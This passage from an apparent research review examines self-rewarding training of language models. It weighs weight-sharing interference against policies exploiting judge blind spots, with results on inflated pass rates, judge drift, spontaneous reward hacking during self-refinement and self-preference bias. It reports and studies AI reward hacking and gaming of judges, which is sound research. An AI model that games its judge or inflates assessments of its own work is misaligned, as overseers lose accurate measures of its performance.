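So when one network plays both roles, how it produces its score matters as well as how many weights the roles share. Razin and colleagues also tested a judge whose score is its probability of answering "Yes" to a grading prompt, and their main conclusions about explicit models held for it too. Such a judge can share every weight with the policy without tying its scores to the exact wording of an answer. But they trained these judges only to judge, so the result doesn't rule out interference from also training the same weights as a policy.

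### What separate adapters preserve and give up

Giving each role its own adapter is the simplest protection against interference, but the policy then no longer learns from practice at judging, which helped in several of the maths and programming experiments.

The critic loses less, because it can still use what the base network has learned. For example, in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, a generator fills in a text block by block, and an adapter-based verifier predicts whether the result will be correct. On small Sudoku puzzles, the generator's internal states contained information about its mistakes that its confidence didn't reveal. A simple classifier using those states separated wrong digits from right ones with an AUC of 0.838, compared with 0.685 for the generator's confidence.

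When the verifier gives a block a low score, the system generates four alternatives and keeps the best. This raised average accuracy on five maths and coding benchmarks from 35.3% to 43.4%, using roughly 2 to 3.5 times the usual computation. The generator's weights never changed, so the critic benefited from shared features without any risk to the policy.

But this verifier only chooses between drafts and doesn't supply rewards for training. During training, a policy's answers would drift away from those its critic had learned from. The researchers trained new verifiers for a generator that had been through reinforcement learning, using that generator's own answers. With adapters, this retraining takes little compute, but it's still necessary.

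### What may decide whether sharing helps

Training for longer could reverse the result of a comparison. If Park and colleagues had stopped early, they would have reported a small advantage for the shared adapter. In the self-rewarding runs by Wu and colleagues, agreement with human rankings also rose before it fell. A single score at the end of a short run is therefore weak evidence for sharing. These studies would be easier to compare if they all published accuracy for both roles throughout training.

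Model size is not a reliable guide to whether sharing weights hurts performance. Santacroce and colleagues found that learning to write and score answers together hurt a 1.3-billion-parameter model but not a 7-billion-parameter one. Yet the 2-billion-parameter model that altered and repaired captions did no worse with shared weights than with adapters, while the 8-billion-parameter SQL model had problems. Results with a fully trained shared network suggest that the number of trainable weights may matter more than the total number, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

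Labels from outside the model seem necessary to train a good shared judge, at least when training starts from a base model. URPO's judge scored at least 22 points lower in runs without preference examples than in runs with them. But outside labels don't always prevent interference. Chen and colleagues got reliable rewards for queries by checking every query against a database, and joint training still went wrong.

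The similarity of the roles is harder to assess. Altering, checking and repairing a caption all require the model to compare words with an image, so practice at one is practice at the others. Searching for evidence and answering from it have less in common. Choosing columns and writing a query both depend on understanding the question and the database, yet their gradients still often conflicted. Two roles can need the same knowledge but train the model toward different outputs, such as a short list for one and a long chain of reasoning for the other.

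Measuring the transfer is probably better than guessing it from a description of the roles. Developers can train each role alone for a while, as the researchers did in the maths experiments, and test the other role before and after. If each kind of training helps the other role, sharing weights is reasonable. If either harms the other role, separate adapters are a precaution that adds little overhead. The test has to run long enough, because the shared adapter in Park and colleagues' experiment looked better at first.

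## Is the problem interference, or a policy exploiting blind spots?

Giving the judge its own adapter stops the policy's updates from changing it, but this only fixes failures caused by sharing weights. If the policy would have learned to exploit the judge anyway, separate adapters won't fix the failure. One way to identify the cause is to check whether the same failure appears with a frozen judge, with a judge from another model family, or with no training at all, since interference can't happen in any of these cases.

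### Rising marks, flat accuracy

Zhou tested self-grading on arithmetic. In each round, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. Zhou also checked the model's answers to 1,319 other problems against an answer key, but never used the results in training. Averaged over three runs, the trained model accepted about 94% of its own answers, while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

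The gap between the two numbers depends on both kinds of judging error. If a is the policy's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m is the share of right answers it rejects, then

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Suppose the policy answers 1,000 problems and gets 200 right. At one trained model's error rates, the judge accepts about 725 of the 800 wrong answers (f = 0.906) and rejects 7 of the 200 right ones (m = 0.035). It passes 918 answers, so the pass rate is 0.918 and the gap is 0.718.

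Since the pass rate f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, which is 0.8 in this example. This bound is arithmetic, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. Zhou calculates it from the accuracy before training, so the gap could exceed it only if accuracy fell. The bound is still useful for showing how large a policy's gap can be. A policy that gets 90% of its answers right can't have a gap above 0.1, however lenient the judge.

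| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4 billion parameters, step-by-step reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4 billion parameters, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Self-training added only about 0.23 to the final gap of 0.735 between the judge's pass rate and the actual accuracy. Before any training, the judge already passed 71.6% of answers when only 20.9% were right, a gap of 0.507.

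The size of the gap also depends on suppressing the model's reasoning, which kept accuracy low on problems it can normally solve. The gap was far smaller when the model reasoned step by step, although that result comes from a single run on a different set of problems. The judge was still unreliable in that run, accepting 54% of wrong answers after training, but there were fewer wrong answers for it to accept. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the policy usually fails.

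### Did the judge have to change?

The frozen copy of the judge also accepted more wrong answers after training, so the increase didn't require the judge to change. On 128 of the test problems, the frozen copy's acceptance rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 with the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.93 with the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.60 to 0.89 with the 14-billion-parameter model. The number of wrong answers hardly changed. The wrong answers the frozen copy accepted after training were also shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so padding doesn't explain the rise.

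It is less clear whether the live judge also became more lenient. In the "self" row of Zhou's comparison of judges, acceptance of wrong answers rises from 0.651 to 0.906 on the full test set, but the comparison doesn't specify whether the trained model or the original did the judging. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Zhou's main results give an acceptance rate of 0.930 after training on the same 128 problems, which matches the frozen judge's 0.93. Either both numbers come from the frozen judge and nobody measured drift, or the live judge had barely drifted.

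Judges from other families also accepted more of the new wrong answers. Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 48% to 57%. The Llama judge also accepted fewer right answers, down from 75% to 65%. Llama's smaller rise on wrong answers suggests that part of the blind spot may be particular to Qwen models, whose acceptance rates rose by 20 to 25 points.

Using several judges together didn't solve the problem. A panel that passed an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it still passed 65% of wrong answers on average after self-training. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that had played no part in training rose from 56% to 85%. According to Zhou, all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each is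 more likely to accept a more plausible answer, a policy that learns to sound plausible will get more wrong answers past all of them.

The inflation disappeared when the answer key, rather than the judge, determined which answers were preferred. With the same data and DPO procedure, the gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO itself. This may also be evidence against interference. Training on the answer key changes the shared weights too, and if Zhou measured the live judge, those updates didn't make it lenient.

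Exploitation doesn't always happen, though. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, accuracy stayed flat in all five runs, but the pass rate rose in only three, by 16 to 21 points.

A similar gap can open without training. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then select programs using its own verdicts. With one program per problem, the rate at which the model passed its own programs exceeded the true success rate by 0.20. With 16 to choose from, the gap was 0.588, although the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. No weights changed, so neither interference nor judge drift can explain the gap. With more programs to choose from, the model more often judged at least one correct.

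### Committing to an answer before judging

Zhou told the judge to work out the answer for itself and reject whenever it was uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. Acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2%, with the policy's answer still in view throughout.

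A judge that follows this rule faithfully accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. The 4-billion-parameter model got 93% of the problems right when it solved them without seeing the policy's answers. As a judge, it should therefore accept at most 7% of wrong answers, and fewer if its mistakes differ from the policy's.

Zhou concludes that seeing a finished answer anchors the judge to it, so that it doesn't really check. Another difference between the prompts may explain some of the improvement. The ordinary grading format lists the score before the explanation, so a model that fills it in that order gives its verdict before writing out any arithmetic. The same model solved only about a fifth of the problems with its reasoning suppressed.

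The method also worked as a training reward. In three runs where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so removing the false rewards was not enough to improve its arithmetic.

Committing to an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding task, it reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The method also needs a definite answer to compare, which essays and advice don't have.

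Letting the judge reason before judging may help on open-ended tasks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies trained against separate judges that didn't reason severely exploited them, while those trained against reasoning judges kept improving according to a stronger judge. However, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* attributes part of that improvement to outputs that exploit judges in general, including the stronger one.

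### Policies also exploit judges with separate weights

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tests exploitation when the policy and judge share no weights. It trains Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic with GRPO, using a separate frozen judge to supply the reward. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, training raised the share of the smaller policy's test answers that the judge accepted from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, accuracy fell to 2%. If a model that judged itself collapsed in the same way, it would be easy to blame interference.

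Average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when the answer key was the reward, so the judges were limiting its gains. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy under the better judges is weak evidence about those judges.

The pairings also give a rough test of whether a judge closely related to the policy is easier to exploit. Three of the judges paired with the larger policy were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. One of the three belonged to the policy's family and was the same size as the policy. The acceptance rates in the table below use a threshold at which each judge initially accepted 80% of right answers.

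| Frozen judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy, starting from 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.677 | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.702 | 55% | 99% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.697 | 54% | 91% | 44% |

The Llama judge was slightly harder to exploit, but the policy lost almost as much accuracy with it as with the judge closely related to the policy. Each pairing had only two to four runs, so small differences mean little. The judge's quality seems to matter more than its origin. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, acceptance of wrong answers rose to only 54%, and accuracy held at 61%.

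### Which of a judge's mistakes spread?

A judge can be wrong about one answer or about a whole class of answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that these two kinds of error have very different effects. Over 814 runs, they used GRPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on trivia. A reply earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The graders included answer keys and several judges, all separate from the policy.

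When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy tended to memorise it for that question only. On training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept wrong answers from a policy it had trained, but the difference was only 3 points on new questions.

Mistaken rejections could spread much further. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama policy answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the policy was asked about former states' capitals that had not appeared in training, and it replied "I don't know" for 98% of those it had previously known. When Yue and Vance blocked that reply, the policy gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

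They then removed the judge and set those 12 verdicts by hand. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key, accepting all 12 made the policy refuse 5% of questions about unseen former capitals, and rejecting all 12 raised that to 90%. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" didn't reveal the loss.

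In Zhou's result, by contrast, the policy's convincing errors did appear on new problems. This is probably because the policy could learn to write confident-looking solutions, which work on many problems, whereas a wrong capital is useful for only one question. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer does carry over. When they rewarded long answers, the policy wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

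Their alternative to a judge resembles committing first, because it fixes the answer key before training. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On a scale of 0 to 100, policies trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained on the real answer key, and they refused only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals that they knew. The method did worse where the untrained model was often confidently wrong. For one model on one set of questions, it scored 3.4 points below training on the real key.

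### Score inflation without training

A model's scores for its own work can also rise when it revises a draft repeatedly. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the model scored an essay and commented on it under one prompt, then rewrote it under another. Three human annotators scored every version using the same criteria.

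With GPT-3.5, the model and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The model's scores then rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. GPT-4's scores were less inflated. No weights changed, so interference did not cause the inflation.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each version without seeing the earlier exchange, and those scores stayed close to the human ones, so the essays weren't especially good at deceiving the model. In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, a fresh copy of the judge accepted the new errors. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge take the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge without the history was also the same model.

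The inflation seems to have depended on the shared conversation. It was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they were given different numbers. With only 23 essays in each condition, the test could have missed a modest effect. A simple precaution is to show the judge only the current draft. Self-rewarding training usually does this already, since the judge scores each answer in a new prompt.

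### Do models favour their own writing?

Self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own text above equally good text by others, is another possible explanation for generous self-grading. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles, and all three favoured their own. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own text, their self-preference rose and fell with that ability.

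A later test cast doubt on how much of this is due to authorship. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better may guess, and each wrong vote for its own answer looks like self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival, and had the judge compare again. If the judge favoured the substitute just as strongly, authorship couldn't be the reason.

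Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the effect reversed. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles a 49% chance of being better, and gave other models' inferior summaries a chance 18 points higher. That figure is based on 59 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior. Some larger models still showed a clear bias on other tests. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

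Other studies disagree about whether self-preference remains once other explanations are controlled for. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic clues from the material and found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and each judge's harshness. Yet *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted after controlling for how predictable the text was to the judge, and was stronger when the judge recognised the text as its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. That comparison holds the answer's quality fixed, but a judge might favour a certain style in any text and also happen to write in it.

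Self-preference probably matters less for self-rewarding training than for leaderboards that compare different models. During training, the judge usually compares several answers by the same model. If it adds half a point to all of them, their ranking stays the same.

A mistake that the policy and judge both make is more dangerous, because it can lead the judge to rank a wrong answer above a right one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges were especially likely to favour their own wrong answers on problems where they performed poorly. Separating the weights after pretraining wouldn't remove these shared mistakes.

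### An experiment to isolate shared weights

These studies show that scores can inflate without interference, but not that interference adds nothing. Some failures do depend on the judge changing, such as the verifier that drifted towards "yes" in the unprotected run by Dash and colleagues, or the meta-judge that came to prefer high scores almost every time. To measure how much shared weights contribute, an experiment would have to train several policies from the same starting model, on the same problems, with different judges:

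1. The policy's current weights do the judging, and training treats the verdict as a fixed number.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model does the judging.
3. A frozen model from another family does the judging, chosen because it starts with similar error rates.

The researchers would measure every policy's accuracy against a hidden answer key. The difference between the first two runs would show the effect of letting policy updates change the judge. The difference between the second and third would roughly indicate whether a common origin matters. The researchers would also need to check the live judge for drift on a fixed set of labelled answers. If the live judge received training of its own, they would need another run that gives the same training to a judge with separate weights, to distinguish the benefit of extra practice at judging from the effect of sharing weights.

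Chen and Pan came close to this with their image generator, where only about a fifth of the loss depended on sharing weights with the judge. That proportion may differ for language models, which can even do better with a live judge.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the reward is the model's confidence in its own answer. When a frozen copy of the model measured confidence, the policy learned after about 100 updates to raise its reward by adding an extra problem that was already solved. Training stayed stable when the policy's current weights measured confidence instead. A judge that grades correctness rather than confidence might behave differently. The result fits an earlier warning in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models. That paper proposed continuing to collect human feedback, which a model that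 only judges itself doesn't get.

Two recent systems suggest that a live judge can stay fairly steady. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a programming agent compares its own attempts. Its agreement with an outside judge stayed at an F1 score of around 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, with some decline late in training. In *SEIF* (2026), a self-judge's agreement with people changed little over three rounds. But the programming agent compares only attempts that have already passed tests, which limits the harm a bad verdict can do.

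No language-model study appears to have run the full experiment. Stranges and Yang trained with both a live judge and a frozen copy, but compared the runs by training loss and left checks against human judgement to later work. Lee, Kim and colleagues found a small advantage for the frozen judge in their SELF-JUDGE experiment, but they measured win rate against another model and didn't track how the live judge changed. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, freezing the verifier made the results worse.

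Zhou already has the hidden answers and a frozen copy of the judge, but used that copy only to grade answers from a policy trained on its own verdicts. Training a second policy on the frozen copy's verdicts would provide the missing comparison. This comparison would need many runs, because two of the five Gemma runs showed no inflation, and that much variation could easily hide an effect of one or two points.
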